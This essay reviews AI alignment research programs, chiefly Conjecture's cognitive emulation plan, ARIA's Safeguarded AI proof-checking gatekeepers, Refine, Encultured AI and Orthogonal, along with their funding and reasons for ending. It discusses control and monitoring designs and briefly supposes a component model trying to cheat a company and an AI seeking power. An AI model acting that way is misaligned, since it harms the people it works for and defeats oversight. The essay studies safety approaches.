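Conjecture presented cognitive emulation (CoEm) in February 2023 as a way to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". If builders know in advance what a system can and cannot do, they do not have to make it share human values. Conjecture wanted systems that were good at chess for the same reasons people are.

Conjecture wanted to reproduce the steps of human thought, using either neural networks or ordinary code. Some readers misunderstood the word "emulation" and thought the project aimed to copy the brain. Conjecture wanted the finished system to be readable, and contrasted it with an uploaded brain, a detailed computer copy of a particular person. People might trust an upload because they trust the person and the copying process, but they could not read what was going on inside it.

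Conjecture used "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing why. Modern language models are mostly Magic, and so is much human intuition. A cognitive emulation (CoEm) system would contain as little Magic as possible, and its builders would keep track of where it was. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default but lets programmers switch off the protection in sections they mark "unsafe", so anyone looking for the cause of such an error can start with those sections.

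Conjecture's other hopes for CoEm depended on keeping the systems' abilities near human level. Laws, contracts and workplaces already limit the damage that people can do, and Conjecture expected them to do the same for AI systems with similar abilities. As a test, it suggested that CoEm systems should be able to replace the people in any organization without much change in how the organization behaves. It also expected that builders could leave out most human emotions and desires while keeping the human ability to work on almost any assigned task. Such systems could then speed up research on aligning more powerful AI.

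Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) explains how the systems would grow. Engineers would build a library of small programs, each able to do one human-level task, and a person would supervise the creation of new ones. Conjecture ruled out autonomous agents, swarms of agents, and using gradient descent to train a complete decision-maker end to end. It expected the remaining danger to come mainly from people misusing the systems.

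### An invoice, step by step

For example, if a company wanted to check suppliers' invoices against its orders, engineers using this design would first ask an experienced clerk how she does it, then write her steps as a program.

| Step | What does the work | What it can return |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the supplier, items and prices from the invoice | Language model trained only for this | A completed form |
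| Find the matching order | Database search | An order, or none |
| Compare quantities and prices | Ordinary code | Match or mismatch |
| Decide whether each description fits the item ordered | Language model trained only for this | Yes, no or unsure |
| Approve the invoice or send it to the clerk | Ordinary code | Approve or send |

Suppose the order says "copier paper" and the invoice says "A4 white, 80 gsm". The model in the fourth step wrongly answers "no", and the program sends the invoice to the clerk. She reads the record of the run, finds the step that failed and asks an engineer to correct it. A single large model could have given her a reason for rejecting the invoice, but she could not have been sure it was the real one.

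Leahy and Alfour write that people can step in by reading a program before it runs, monitoring and pausing it while it runs, or examining the record afterward. They compare the usual way of improving AI to working on an enormous old database program, where changing one line breaks thousands of tests and no engineer understands the whole. Engineers can still test individual parts of the database code, which nobody can do properly inside a neural network.

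The invoice program is also bounded, because no step lets it send money or write to suppliers. Even if the model in the fourth step were trying to cheat the company, it could only get a bad invoice approved or a good one delayed. But this protection comes from the narrow choice of answers, and it would work just as well if the model reasoned nothing like a human.

This kind of bound weakens as tasks become harder. One decision with three possible answers gives three cases to check, two such decisions give nine, and twenty give 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. Engineers can keep the number of cases manageable by dividing the program into sections and checking each separately, but only if the sections affect one another in simple ways. If a step has to produce a research plan or a piece of software, nobody can list its possible answers.

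Another limit is that the clerk may be unable to explain her own judgments, such as what looks odd to her when her instructions end with "and tell me if anything looks odd". One chess player who read Conjecture's proposal said that his good moves came mostly from an intuition he could not put into words, and that the chess program AlphaZero seemed to him to play in much the same way. A faithful copy of human thinking might therefore contain a great deal of Magic. Leahy and Alfour hoped to write down such intuitions eventually, beginning with tricks that mathematicians mostly pass on by word of mouth.

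### The promise of perfect accuracy

In February 2024, Leahy wrote that Conjecture was combining software with specially trained language models to perform basic building blocks of thought "with perfect accuracy". A CoEm system told to do ten simple tasks in order would do them every time without going off task. Ordinary code can meet this standard. The invoice program, for example, will compare prices correctly whenever the form is right.

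Showing that a language model meets this standard is much harder. If a model makes errors at a rate e, its chance of passing n tests without an error is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% gives e ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 invoices without a mistake, the company could be about 95% confident only that the model errs less than once in a thousand invoices. At 100,000 invoices a year, that still allows up to 100 errors. The company might accept that, but it isn't perfection. Conjecture did not publish even a modest test like this one.

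Leahy promised that such a system could repeat a task any number of times. Developers can nearly achieve this for an input that never changes by removing most of the randomness from a model's answers, but a business needs correct results on new invoices.

### How it differed from factored cognition

Conjecture did not claim to have invented these ideas and named Ought, Christiano, Wentworth and MIRI among those who had proposed similar ones. CoEm resembles factored cognition because both break up a task so that people can check the pieces.

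Christiano's amplification uses the steps of a decomposed task to train a model that then answers on its own. In CoEm, engineers keep the steps as the final system, a program that people can read, and do not train a model to replace it. CoEm also does not require workers to be ignorant of the wider problem, so a component can have as much context as its job needs.

Amplification was also meant to produce answers better than any one person could give, while still reflecting that person's judgment, whereas Conjecture wanted to keep its systems within human ability and saw that limit as the main source of safety. Ought's later work on Elicit was closer to CoEm, since its developers also wrote a workflow in advance and looked through records to find faulty steps.

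### The parts Conjecture never specified

Conjecture withheld most technical details in 2023 because other companies were racing to build more powerful AI. One reader asked why it would hide a method for keeping AI under control, and others asked for a concrete line of research. Conjecture could have answered that a method for making AI more reliable might also make it more powerful, which was the concern behind its infohazard policy. But without the details, outsiders had a description of the desired systems and little about how to build them, and one critic called the proposal a wish rather than a research agenda.

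The December 2024 roadmap filled in much of the software engineering but left out the central part, an account of what human cognition is and how to achieve it. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had a lot to say about this, but that it would "have to wait for another day". They gave no list of the building blocks of thought, no way to tell whether a program reasons like a person, and no method for calculating what a large system can do from the limits of its parts.

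In a discussion of the roadmap, Leahy admitted that nobody can say in advance which problems suit ordinary code and which need a neural network. He did not expect a theory of this any sooner than a solution to P versus NP, one of the hardest open questions in computer science. Until then, he wanted engineers to use code wherever they could and restrict the neural parts as tightly as possible. This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee how capable a system built this way can become.

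### Keeping a library of skills readable

Leahy and Alfour used Voyager, a program that uses GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft, as their example of a growing system. GPT-4 writes short programs called skills instead of controlling the game directly. New skills can use old ones, so a program that builds a chest can call one that gathers wood. The system becomes more capable while GPT-4 stays the same, and people can read everything the system has learned.

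They wanted to extend the idea to a system that operates an ordinary computer. They conceded that this would be quite unsafe by default, since nothing would limit what the system might learn to do. But each skill is a normal program, so people could measure its complexity and reject any skill they could not follow.

Voyager also shows how quickly such a library gets messy. It began with sensible skills for making a chest or mining coal, but later wrote separate ones for catching exactly five fish safely and a "version 2" of a skill for mining five pieces of coal. A person can read any one of these, but thousands of overlapping skills would be much harder to understand together. Leahy and Alfour called this the main problem to solve at this stage and proposed stricter programming rules, better debugging tools and more human review.

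### Could it compete?

Many readers doubted that CoEm could keep up with models trained end to end. One argued that it would be harder to build than any other general AI, and that it resembled the hand-assembled systems of earlier decades, when AI worked poorly until researchers switched to the opaque methods Conjecture wanted to avoid. Conjecture had already conceded that CoEm was a slower route to general AI, and that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, was stronger than Deep Blue, which had needed a great deal of work by experts.

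Conjecture's commercial argument was that businesses would choose a reliable system over a more capable but erratic one. The argument holds for tasks such as processing invoices, but it is much weaker for tasks that only the most capable models can do. It also assumes that models trained end to end will stay erratic. If they become dependable enough, a company that cares only about results has no reason to pay for readable steps.

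The other answer was to rely on international rules. Conjecture assumed these would stop anyone from building a faster and more dangerous rival to CoEm, so its builders could accept safety measures with serious drawbacks. Most alignment researchers try to keep such drawbacks small because AI companies would otherwise ignore their work. A former intern described Conjecture's strategy in a 2023 account, and the company's staff commented on a draft. The strategy led Conjecture to put a lot of effort into persuading people that the AI companies' plans were not the only possible future. The intern had expected a company focused on CoEm and was confused to find so much else going on.

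This makes the plan more coherent, but it also means CoEm depends on much the same political success that MIRI was seeking. If governments enforce such rules, CoEm is one way to use the time gained. Otherwise, a single developer with an opaque, more powerful system could make Conjecture's caution irrelevant.

### Would it stay readable and safe?

A reader of the roadmap objected that developers often trade readability for capability, and that Conjecture would be tempted to do the same. Leahy replied that anyone who did so would no longer be following the CoEm approach, and that choosing unreadable systems is a political decision rather than a technical one. The reader thought this was a bad place to rely on government, since the line between readable and unreadable is vague and the reward for crossing it is large. Leahy's reply is true by definition, but a builder could not use it to notice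 that the line has been crossed. Ought had met the same difficulty when it observed that systems with meaningful parts tend to lose them once developers optimize for the final score.

Even a carefully built CoEm system would contain language models that nobody fully understands. Leahy and Alfour acknowledged that builders cannot know everything an existing model has learned. Their long-term solution was an "empty" language model, which would first learn patterns of reasoning without any facts. Developers would then add facts one at a time and check what the model concluded from each. A programming model, for example, should not pick up human psychology from comments in code.

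Conjecture could not afford to build a model that separated reasoning from facts. Leahy said he lacked the computers and staff to research training models from scratch. A reader suggested that a doctoral student with two graphics processors could start the work, or that Conjecture could offer a prize. A small model would not have proved that the method works at scale, but it could have shown whether reasoning and facts can be separated at all. Conjecture worked instead on predicting what existing models learn from small amounts of extra training.

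Human-level ability may also be less safe than it sounds. One critic argued that a single system thinking at human speed is of little use, because a company could hire a person instead. A thousand copies running a thousand times faster would do as much thinking in a day as one person does in about 2,700 years, and nobody has experience controlling anything like that. Another reader doubted that people were good at building safe institutions even out of humans, citing AI companies as an example. Conjecture had said that it considered people familiar, not inherently safe, and that their failures usually have limits. That familiarity depends on how fast minds run and how many there are, as well as on how each one reasons, so CoEm would have to restrict speed and numbers too.

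Leahy thought CoEm would make the classic problems of alignment avoidable, though he did not claim it would solve them. One such problem is an AI system that seeks power because power helps with almost any goal. Engineers who could not predict a system's behavior could decide not to build it. He also suspected that people talked about "agents" and "goals" because they poorly understood how AI works, much as someone who knew no cell biology might have only psychology to explain a person. His critic thought these concepts were more like Newton's physics, which is still useful even though physicists now have a more detailed theory. On that view, a system able to do difficult research will have something like goals however its engineers describe its parts, and years of work on simple tasks may never address the problem that matters.

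### What would be left if the company failed

One reader of the 2023 proposal came away expecting less of Conjecture overall. This reader argued that a small laboratory has influence mainly by producing work that others can add to their own, as Conjecture had done with interpretability and simulators. The reader thought CoEm was so separate from other research that it would matter only if Conjecture succeeded spectacularly. Another reader defended the gamble, arguing that too few people tend to work on projects that will probably achieve nothing but might achieve a great deal.

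Both readers were right about the kind of bet CoEm was, but the first reader's prediction has held up better so far. Sparse autoencoders spread because any group with a network could try them. No other alignment group is known to have made comparable use of CoEm, and since Conjecture published neither its training methods nor its results, other groups had little to adopt.

Critics who reviewed Conjecture in mid-2023 were unimpressed with its research. They counted at least 22 employees and estimated that about a third were developing products, though they noted that the company's infohazard policy might have kept some research out of public view. Conjecture had already conceded in a retrospective that its early research had achieved little. The two sides disagreed more about products. Conjecture had said in 2022 that its product work would draw on the company's software without taking resources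 from research. That is hard to reconcile with an estimated third of the staff working on products, unless the income would fund research that could not otherwise have happened.

Others thought Conjecture was too combative. It treated the AI companies as opponents, and a group connected with it ran advertisements against safety measures it considered too weak. Critics said that Conjecture's pessimism was a minority view even among safety researchers, and that a minority should be careful about acting alone when a mistake could hurt everyone. They urged it to test its assumptions and talk more with people who disagreed. The former intern was more sympathetic, but also thought isolation was the most serious risk to the strategy, because a small group that rejects the outside consensus can easily stop noticing its own errors.

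### What Conjecture built

By the end of 2024 Conjecture had working software, though mostly for the early stages of its plan.

| Part of the plan | State reported by Leahy and Alfour in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Tactics, a platform for writing and running small AI programs | Open to the public |
| CTAC, a programming language for them | Available as an early proof of concept |
| Tools for finding faults in prompts and networks | Partly built, but not ready for wider release |
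| Controlled teaching of existing models | "Significant progress", with no results given |
| Empty language models | Too expensive to pursue |
| Cognitive emulation itself | "A fair amount of work" done, with details postponed |

Tactics handled routine work such as databases, logins and connections to language models. A single line asking a model for a random fluffy mammal was enough to create a working online service. Leahy and Alfour wrote that poor tools had repeatedly slowed their researchers more than a lack of ideas had. Ought had also put much of its effort into software before testing its main idea.

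CTAC was closer to the original purpose. It borrowed from a language mathematicians use to write computer-checked proofs, which has a command that tries a step and undoes all its effects if it fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for AI programs, including one that would stop a program when its recent behavior looked wrong and wait for a person. They also imagined a language that tracked how uncertain each result was.

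These tools could make AI programs easier to write and inspect, but they are weak evidence for cognitive emulation because someone could use the same platform to run an opaque model with hardly any restrictions. The roadmap included no error rates, no comparison with an ordinary language model and no case in which Conjecture predicted a system's limits and then tested the prediction. Leahy had mentioned a first group of enterprise customers in early 2024 but had not named them or said what the systems did for them.

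### Leahy's move to ControlAI

The newest articles on Conjecture's home page date from December 2024. They are the roadmap and two tutorials for Tactics, one on making a text-based game and the other on imitating an existing web game. None of them announces an end to cognitive emulation, and the roadmap still presents it as the final stage of the plan. In March 2026, Leahy said that Conjecture was drawing to a close. Cognitive emulation remained untested in public, and the closure alone doesn't show whether it would have worked.

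Leahy advised the campaign group ControlAI before becoming its US director. His profile on the group's website describes him as "now focused on policy solutions" and lists governments he has briefed, including those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The group wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. It does not support measures that it thinks would leave the risk of extinction unchanged, such as a moratorium on data centers.

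ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff since mid-2025 and helped people send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. The count of briefings starts months before Leahy took over the American work. Neither figure measures support for a ban, since a politician who attends a briefing may still vote against one. Leahy's job continues one half of Conjecture's strategy. CoEm needed governments to hold back faster and less readable systems, and he now works on that full time.

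## Other unconventional programs that ended or changed course

Ought, MIRI and Conjecture left long public records, which makes them easy to study but may also make them unusual. Three other programs stopped or changed aim and are documented well enough for comparison: Refine, a training program for new alignment researchers; Encultured AI, a company that planned to test AI in a video game; and Safeguarded AI, a program funded by a British public agency.

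### Refine

Conjecture conceded in 2022 that its incubator, Refine, fell short. Adam Shimi, who ran it, explained how in *What I Learned Running Refine* (Shimi, 2022). He wanted to produce researchers like Christiano and Wentworth, with radically different agendas of their own, rather than more recruits for existing approaches. If nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, researchers cover more ground by pursuing different ideas.

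Developing a new approach is hard to teach because mentors can only pass on methods that already exist. Participants have to understand the problem well enough to see where current ideas fail, without adopting the assumptions behind those ideas.

Refine ran a single cohort of five people. They were publishing posts by August 2022, according to LessWrong's *Refine* page, and finished that autumn. Shimi scored the outcome as zero out of five. Two participants had their own research ideas, but these were fairly close to established work, and a third was still developing one. The fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training first.

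The score is weak evidence about the idea. If each participant had a one-in-ten chance of founding a radically new agenda, a cohort of five would produce no such agenda 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). The participants also wrote about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the program.

Shimi's diagnosis is more useful than his score. He had advertised mainly on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, which were unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He had spent much of the program discussing two of his own frameworks and commenting on participants' ideas. In hindsight, he would have started with a survey of the field and exercises in finding flaws in existing accounts of alignment.

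He gave three reasons for not running a second cohort. Doing it properly would take more effort, another training program called SERI MATS was growing quickly, and he thought his own research at Conjecture was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the goal, because training people to find new approaches leaves the hardest question to the next generation.

MATS took an interest in some of Shimi's material, including a reading list on how science advances through productive mistakes. But a commenter pointed out that MATS pairs each participant with a mentor, which tends to favor the mentor's approach. Shimi did not expect MATS to take over Refine's search for people from very different backgrounds.

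### Encultured AI

Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, cut his work at the University of California, Berkeley to about a day a week in spring 2022 and became full-time head of Encultured AI. He and his co-founder, Nick Hay, planned an online game in which researchers could test AI systems among human players.

The founders believed that some important human values are simple enough for genes to encode and for other mammals to share. They meant the emotions that help animals manage boundaries between individuals, such as nurturance, playfulness, fear and anger. A written test is a poor way to check whether an AI system respects such boundaries. In a game, a player might ask an AI helper to fetch wood quickly, and researchers could see whether it tore down a neighbor's fence to get it.

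The game had to be fun to attract enough players, but being fun may have little to do with being a good safety test. People also behave differently when nothing real is at stake. For example, a player might laugh when an AI burns down a virtual house but would not want that AI near a real one. *Announcing Encultured AI* made modest claims about what the game could do, and the founders asked readers not to judge the company by whether it made the whole world safe.

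Encultured AI's founders had nearly made healthcare their first choice. *Encultured AI, Part 2* explains that products such as prosthetics would have let the company study how AI should assist real people, and that countries do not fear one another's progress in medicine. Privacy rules, which made data hard to get, put the founders off.

By 2024 the company had moved to healthcare anyway. It now does business as HealthcareAgents, according to Critch's biography in Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch*. His résumé, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch* in April 2026, gives a third name, theMultiplicity.ai. Encultured is not known to have released a game or a benchmark, so other researchers had little to reuse beyond the founders' essays. It is also not known to have publicly explained how it got past the data problem or what went wrong with the game.

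### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is much larger than the other two. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave it £59 million to run from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, designed it around the idea that people could use a powerful AI system without trusting it if each of its outputs came with a proof.

To control a power grid, for example, engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen, such as a blackout. An AI system then designs a controller, along with a certificate showing that the controller meets the specification. A "gatekeeper" checks the certificate and lets the controller run only if the certificate passes.

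One kind of certificate gives each state x of the grid a danger score B(x), which is never negative. Every blackout has a score of at least 1. From any other state, the expected score one step later must be no higher than it is now:

E[B(next state)] ≤ B(x)

If the grid starts with a score of 0.001, the chance that it ever reaches a blackout is at most 0.1%. A higher chance would push the average score above its starting value, which the rule forbids. Finding such a function for a grid run by a neural network can take an enormous search, but checking one takes far less computation. The AI system can therefore do the search, and people only have to trust the checker.

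The difficulty lies in the model, because the proof applies only to its equations. If the engineers left out storms that bring down several lines at once, the 0.1% does not cover them. A real grid also combines switches, continuous currents, random weather and neural networks, which engineers usually describe in separate mathematical languages. ARIA paid researchers to develop a common language for them.

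The program originally had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to make AI systems good at using those tools, and applications in areas such as energy and clinical trials. For the machine learning part, ARIA funded teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals, and planned to then give one organization £18 million, about 30% of the whole budget. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of October 1, 2025.

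ARIA cancelled the competition close to that deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that every leading model of the past year was more capable than he had expected. He now thought that ordinary AI companies would soon supply many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

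ARIA next changed the program's applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chatbot, assuming that companies might not make the riskiest models openly available. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had proved that assumption wrong. A gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to use one, so it helps much less once anyone can get a similar model without it. ARIA dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems, let the first round finish, and turned mainly to cybersecurity.

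Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over as director, and davidad became an adviser. Ammann wrote in the program's new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA had moved the £18 million to the tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers cannot easily break.

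This method is more likely to work in cybersecurity, because a program's code is already a formal object and engineers have to guess less about what they are modeling than they do with a grid. A decade ago, an American military research program showed that formally verified software components could withstand sustained attacks, even aboard a crewed helicopter. ARIA hopes to extend this to large systems, where writing proofs by hand becomes very laborious.

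ARIA's forecast about AI companies looks reasonable so far, at least for programming. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific toolkit that would have taken a person 2 to 17 weeks. The test is weaker evidence about the harder job of deciding what a system should guarantee, because the model had an existing program to match. The specification for a power grid has to come from people who may disagree about acceptable risks.

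The program has not yet shown that a gatekeeper can run a critical physical system. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA intends to release the tools as open source for other groups to build on. By December 2026, ARIA was using its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to invite teams to build security software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team trying to break each system.

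### Why the programs stopped or changed

The table sorts these programs and the three main groups by the reasons their leaders gave. Some appear more than once because they changed course several times or their leaders gave several reasons.

| Reason | Main reason | Contributing reason |
|---|---|---|
| No results | MIRI's undisclosed research; Conjecture's early research | Refine |
| Time running out | MIRI's agent foundations | MIRI's undisclosed research; Safeguarded AI's move to cybersecurity |
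| No money | None | Conjecture's early research |
| A better opportunity | Ought's trials with people; Refine; Encultured AI's game; Safeguarded AI's machine learning | None |
| People leaving | None | None |
| No clear reason given | Conjecture's cognitive emulation | None |

Encultured fits its row only loosely, since the founders explained why healthcare appealed to them but not why they gave up the game. In the other three cases in that row, what the program was trying to make had begun to be available elsewhere. Language models could replace Ought's human participants, MATS was training researchers, and AI companies were building the abilities that ARIA had planned to buy. This is a good reason to stop spending money on a program, but it leaves the original idea untested.

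A better opportunity is also the most comfortable reason to give, because it lets a group move on without calling anything a failure. Shimi, however, said both that Refine had missed its target and that he had something better to do.

None of the six groups is known to have dropped its central idea because a decisive experiment refuted it. Their leaders mostly acted on forecasts, slow progress or a change in what other people were doing. The three main groups look fairly typical in this respect.

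### Programs that end without an announcement

The gap in the "no money" row may reflect who writes retrospectives. Shimi had a job at Conjecture and ARIA had a budget, so both had the means to explain what happened. A researcher whose grant runs out may take another job without writing a retrospective. A list of documented endings therefore leaves out groups that stopped without publishing an explanation, and probably includes too few that ran out of money.

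Orthogonal, a small group founded by Tamsin Leake, is similarly hard to classify. Leake wanted to give an AI system a goal written entirely in mathematics. Her main candidate, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), starts with a real person who receives a file containing a question, works on it for a fixed time and saves an answer. The AI system would have to work out what the person would have saved if the file had contained a different question. Those answers would define what the system should do.

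Leake and Persson set out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. The formula has to pick out one file from a complete description of the physical universe, and no computer could calculate the imagined history exactly. A defender argued in a discussion of *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* that a file is still easier to pick out than a physical substance such as diamond. The drawback is that the person answering the questions gets all the power.

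There is no known announcement that this work has ended, and Leake's profile still described her as Orthogonal's head of research in March 2026, though profiles can stay online for years after work stops. A lack of new posts would not show that the work had stopped, because Leake had said in *Orthogonal* that the group might share its research only through unlisted pages. She cited Conjecture's infohazard policy as a model, a rare case of another group reusing it.

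The best evidence on programs that ended without an announcement comes from annual surveys of the field. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) said that researchers had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), includes a "graveyard" of inactive work and a separate list of agendas that had published nothing that year. The graveyard has at least five entries, including MIRI's agent foundations and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The other list has at least two, from Anthropic and xAI.

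Both lists can mislead. One graveyard entry, David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, appears elsewhere in the same survey at its new home, the Mila institute. Anthropic's silent agenda concerned checking the reasoning that models write out, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) counts 17 publications on closely related work. The 2024 survey also initially left out Steve Byrnes, who was still actively studying how the brain produces social instincts. The reviewers added him after he pointed this out.

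The surveys track ideas more closely than groups, so they can miss other programs that ended. The 2025 edition lists ten publications on agent foundations, which makes the topic look active even though MIRI had closed its team in that area. Other programs changed gradually. Shard theory, which tried to explain an agent's values as a collection of competing influences formed during training, had become mainly experimental work on neural networks by 2024.

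The number of programs that end without public notice can still be roughly estimated. The 2023 survey suggested that the active agendas had changed completely in five years, which would mean that about a fifth ended each year. Many had probably changed only their names, so a tenth may be closer. The 2025 survey has just over 70 headings, excluding its entries for individual companies. At those rates, 7 to 14 would end each year. If about five of those endings become publicly known, as in 2024, two to nine do not.

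This figure could be much too high or much too low. The reviewers spent only an hour or two on each entry and used only public information, and most headings cover several groups. No 2026 edition is known to have appeared by early December, though the last one came out in mid-December and its authors were considering a continuously updated version. Even at the low end of the estimate, more programs would have ended silently since 2022 than the six that can be compared here.

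## What the programs cost

Ought spent about $10 million between March 2017 and February 2024. MIRI spent about $50 million from 2013, when it took up agent foundations, to the end of 2024. Conjecture received roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from investors, and no later funding round is known. These groups also built products, ran campaigns and searched for new ideas, so the research programs that stalled or ended probably cost between $21 million and $40 million in total.

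Funders publish many of their grants, and American nonprofits report their income and spending on tax returns, which the news organization ProPublica puts online. A grant appears as income and again when the group spends it, so adding income and spending would count the same money twice.

### Grants, gifts and investments

Open Philanthropy's *Ought* (2020) lists three grants to Ought totaling $3.1 million, and no later grant is known. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI four general support grants totaling $14.6 million. It added to the third of these in November 2019, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) gives the new total for that grant.

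The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund supported both groups. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists $50,000 for each. Ought's largest known grant was $5 million for Elicit from the FTX Future Fund, a quarter of the $20 million that Future Fund (2022) reported giving for AI work in its first four months.

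| Recipient | Date | Source | Amount | Period or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 | One to three years |
| Ought | April 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | Unrestricted |
| Ought | November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | Two years |
| Ought | 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 | General support |
| Ought | 2019, 2021 and 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,000,000 in three grants | General support |
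| Ought | 2022 | Future Fund | $5,000,000 | Elicit |
| MIRI | 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | General support |
| MIRI | October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| MIRI | February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| MIRI | 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 | Two years |
| MIRI | 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $903,000 | General support |
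| MIRI | 2021 | Anonymous donor | $15,592,829 | Yearly limits until 2025 |
| MIRI | May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4,378,159 | No stated limits |
| MIRI | December 2025 to early 2026 | Fundraiser and two large gifts | $16.3 million | After the turn to policy |
| Conjecture | 2022 | Mostly venture investors | About $10 million | The whole company |
| Elicit | September 2023 | Venture investors | $9 million | The company after it left Ought |
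| Elicit | February 2025 | Venture investors | $22 million | The same |

Ought's tax returns show $14.6 million in contributions, but the listed grants account for only about $9.2 million. Christiano's 2018 grant must be part of the rest, but its size is unknown. EA Forum's *Ought* puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's support at nearly $800,000 by July 2022, while the fund's own list adds up to $642,000 by then.

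Conjecture chose to be a for-profit company because it expected to raise investment quickly that way and keep its freedom to expand alignment research. Its investors would bear the loss if the company failed, and most of them would probably have otherwise put the money into other startups rather than alignment.

### Ben Delo's share

MIRI (2020) announced that $1.46 million of its largest Open Philanthropy grant, about 19%, came from a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Under the partnership, Delo would provide about $5 million a year at first, and Open Philanthropy would decide which long-term causes received it (Karnofsky, 2019, *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*).

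After prosecutors charged Delo, Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership. It never received any money from him. MIRI got the full grant, all of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, so it depended even more on one couple's fortune than it had first reported.

### Twenty million dollars in cryptocurrency

MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) describes two gifts totaling $20 million. An anonymous donor, who had already given about $1 million in 2017, sent digital tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave $4.4 million.

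These gifts slightly exceeded MIRI's total spending during the four years of its undisclosed research, and they arrived five months after Soares wrote that this research had largely failed. They paid for MIRI's later work. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* shows that from 2022 to 2024 MIRI took in less than $2 million a year and spent between $5.3 million and $6.9 million a year. Without the gifts, it would have needed new donors or deep cuts at a time when it had no main plan.

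### The cost of Ought's trials

By the end of its financial year in February 2020, two months after the trials with human participants ended, Ought had spent $1.8 million since its first tax return, according to ProPublica's *Ought Inc*. That total also covers software and some early work on language models. If the trials accounted for at least 70% of it, they cost between $1.3 million and $1.8 million. Ought spent another $8.3 million over the next four years, mostly on its forecasting tool and Elicit.

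Open Philanthropy described Ought's work as factored cognition in both of its last two grants to Ought, worth $2.6 million. It made the first only weeks before the trials ended, and in February 2020 Ought still had $3.8 million in net assets, more than twice what the trials had cost. Most of the money Open Philanthropy gave for factored cognition therefore paid for Ought's work after the trials.

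In the year to February 2020, five people earned more than 90% of Ought's salaries. Ought spent $1.2 million that year, including software, administration and other costs, or about $240,000 for each of the five. Three years later, it spent about $310,000 per employee, based on the ten employees listed in Cause IQ's *Ought*.

Ought's final cost is uncertain. Its net assets fell by $3.75 million in the year of the spin-off, although it spent only $0.25 million more than it took in. Some of the unexplained $3.5 million may have passed to Elicit with the product. Ought may also get money back from its stake in Elicit. It is not known to have published the size of that stake, but at Elicit's 2025 valuation of $100 million, a 10% stake would have been worth about as much as Ought had spent in total.

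### The cost of MIRI's undisclosed research

MIRI called the research it began in 2017 its largest focus, but it also ran many other programs. The research could have used a third of the budget or two-thirds, so the table gives estimates for both cases and the midpoint. Each estimate includes a proportional share of rent, administration and fundraising.

| Year | MIRI's total spending | One-third | Half | Two-thirds |
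|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.12 million | $0.71 million | $1.06 million | $1.42 million |
| 2018 | $3.66 million | $1.22 million | $1.83 million | $2.44 million |
| 2019 | $6.05 million | $2.02 million | $3.03 million | $4.03 million |
| 2020 | $7.72 million | $2.57 million | $3.86 million | $5.14 million |
| All four years | $19.55 million | $6.52 million | $9.77 million | $13.03 million |

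The 2020 figure comes from MIRI's tax return and is a little higher than the "slightly above $7.4M" that MIRI expected that December.

MIRI's growth offers a rough check on these estimates. If it had kept spending at its 2016 level, the four years would have cost $7.1 million, which is $12.5 million less than they did. The new research was probably the main reason for the increase, which suggests a cost in the upper half of the range. But some of the extra money went to other things, such as moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic in 2020. MIRI also paid Kmett, its best-paid employee, about $1.05 million from 2018 to 2020, roughly 6% of its spending, and he says he had only a peripheral role in the private projects.

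Open Philanthropy's grants covered about half of MIRI's spending over these four years. If they covered the same share of the undisclosed research, Moskovitz and Tuna paid nearly $5 million of its cost, based on the middle estimate.

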